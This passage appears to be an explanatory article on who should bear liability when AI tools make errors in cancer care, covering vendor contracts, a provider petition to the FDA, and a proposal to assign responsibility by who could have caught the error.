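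Some AI vendors are trying to avoid liability. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology, a network of American cancer practices, said that its recent contract with Anthropic places no liability on the vendor. He said that as such terms spread, the risk will move to practices and doctors. Puneeth Indurlal of the American Oncology Network gave the example of an agent that sorts patients' symptom reports and fails to pass on a serious one. He said the clinician would still be liable, even though nothing had appeared on screen for them to review.

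In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Providers have an obvious interest in this position, but the argument is sound for errors that show up only across many patients. A doctor who sees 20 patients a week may never notice that a model treats missing test results as favourable, but a developer can discover this by running the model on thousands of cases.

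The argument is weaker for errors that depend on the individual patient. The developer can't know that the record omits a heart attack, or that the patient has changed her mind about chemotherapy. Doctors would have less reason to check for such things if developers carried all the liability. But if doctors carry it all, developers have less reason to look for patterns of error, and doctors may protect themselves by ignoring good advice or by following all advice, whichever looks easier to defend in court.

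Assigning responsibility to whoever could have found the error would avoid both problems. The developer would answer for an outdated guideline or a systematic mistake, the hospital for failing to monitor the system or give reviewers enough time, and the doctor for missing facts about the patient that a careful colleague would have checked. To do this, a court would need a record of the software's recommendation, the version and sources it used, and the doctor's changes. Indurlal told the conference that practices should not adopt a tool whose recommendations they can't trace.
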